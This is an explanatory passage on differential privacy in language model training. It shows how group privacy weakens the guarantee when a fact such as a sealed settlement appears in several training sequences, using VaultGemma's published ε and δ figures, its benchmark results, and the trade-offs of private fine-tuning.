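Differential privacy, the guarantee that one record barely changes the result, can protect a fact that appears in a single record. When several records contain the fact, the guarantee weakens with each of them. Let D₀ be a training set with K records that mention a sealed settlement, and remove them one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_K. Each step changes one record, so each step can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With δ = 0, multiplying the K steps together gives

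Pr[M(D₀) in S] ≤ e^(Kε) × Pr[M(D_K) in S].

A guarantee of ε for one record is thus a guarantee of only Kε for a fact spread over K records, a property called group privacy. Google trained the language model VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, and Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of training text. The table shows how far the model could raise an outsider's confidence that a fact is true, ignoring δ.

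| Sequences that contain the fact | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 times | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 403 times | 99.8% | 29% |
| 5 | 22,000 times | over 99.99% | 96% |

These are upper limits, and a real model may reveal far less, but beyond a few sequences the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The δ term also grows with the number of sequences. Calculated from the two published figures alone, it exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, and from that point the guarantee sets no limit.

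A single long document can reach that number. Build Fast with AI's *VaultGemma* gives the protected sequence length as 1,024 tokens. A 14,000-token exhibit would span 14 sequences, so the formal guarantee covers each page or two but not the whole exhibit. A name that appears on every page has less protection than one that appears once.

The guarantee is partly meant to allow this. A model that could learn nothing from many documents together would be useless, and a fact reported in ten newspapers is no longer one person's secret. In the table of court examples, private training helps protect the settlement amount, which appears only in a sealed agreement, but it does little to hide that the heater company knew about the fault, which the public can read about anyway.

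### What private training costs

The usual method limits how far any one sequence can move the model's parameters in each training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the noise makes training less stable and changes the rules developers use to predict how performance grows with computation. Developers can reduce the effect of the noise by averaging over many more sequences in each step, which takes more computing power.

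VaultGemma has one billion parameters, and in September 2025 Google described it as the most capable model trained privately from scratch. Google reports that it scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations where guessing gets 25%, and 68% on PIQA, where guessing gets 50%. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. That is roughly the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Small models already do badly on trivia, but private training probably makes this worse, because the algorithm handles an obscure fact that appears in one or two documents the same way as a secret.

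A developer can get a better model by training on public text in the ordinary way and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report, warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data and can create a false sense of security. A sealed brief that an archive copied before the sealing would be in the public text, which is unprotected. However, if a court or law firm fine-tunes a public model on its own closed files, this method protects the files that need it.

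Such an institution could also solve much of the group problem by treating all the documents in a case as one record. The guarantee would then cover the whole case, however many filings repeat the same name, though with more noise or less accurate results. Docket numbers show which documents belong together. A developer who trains on the open web has no such label for the opinion, the magazine article and the newspaper reports about one lawsuit, so cannot tell which texts to protect as a group.
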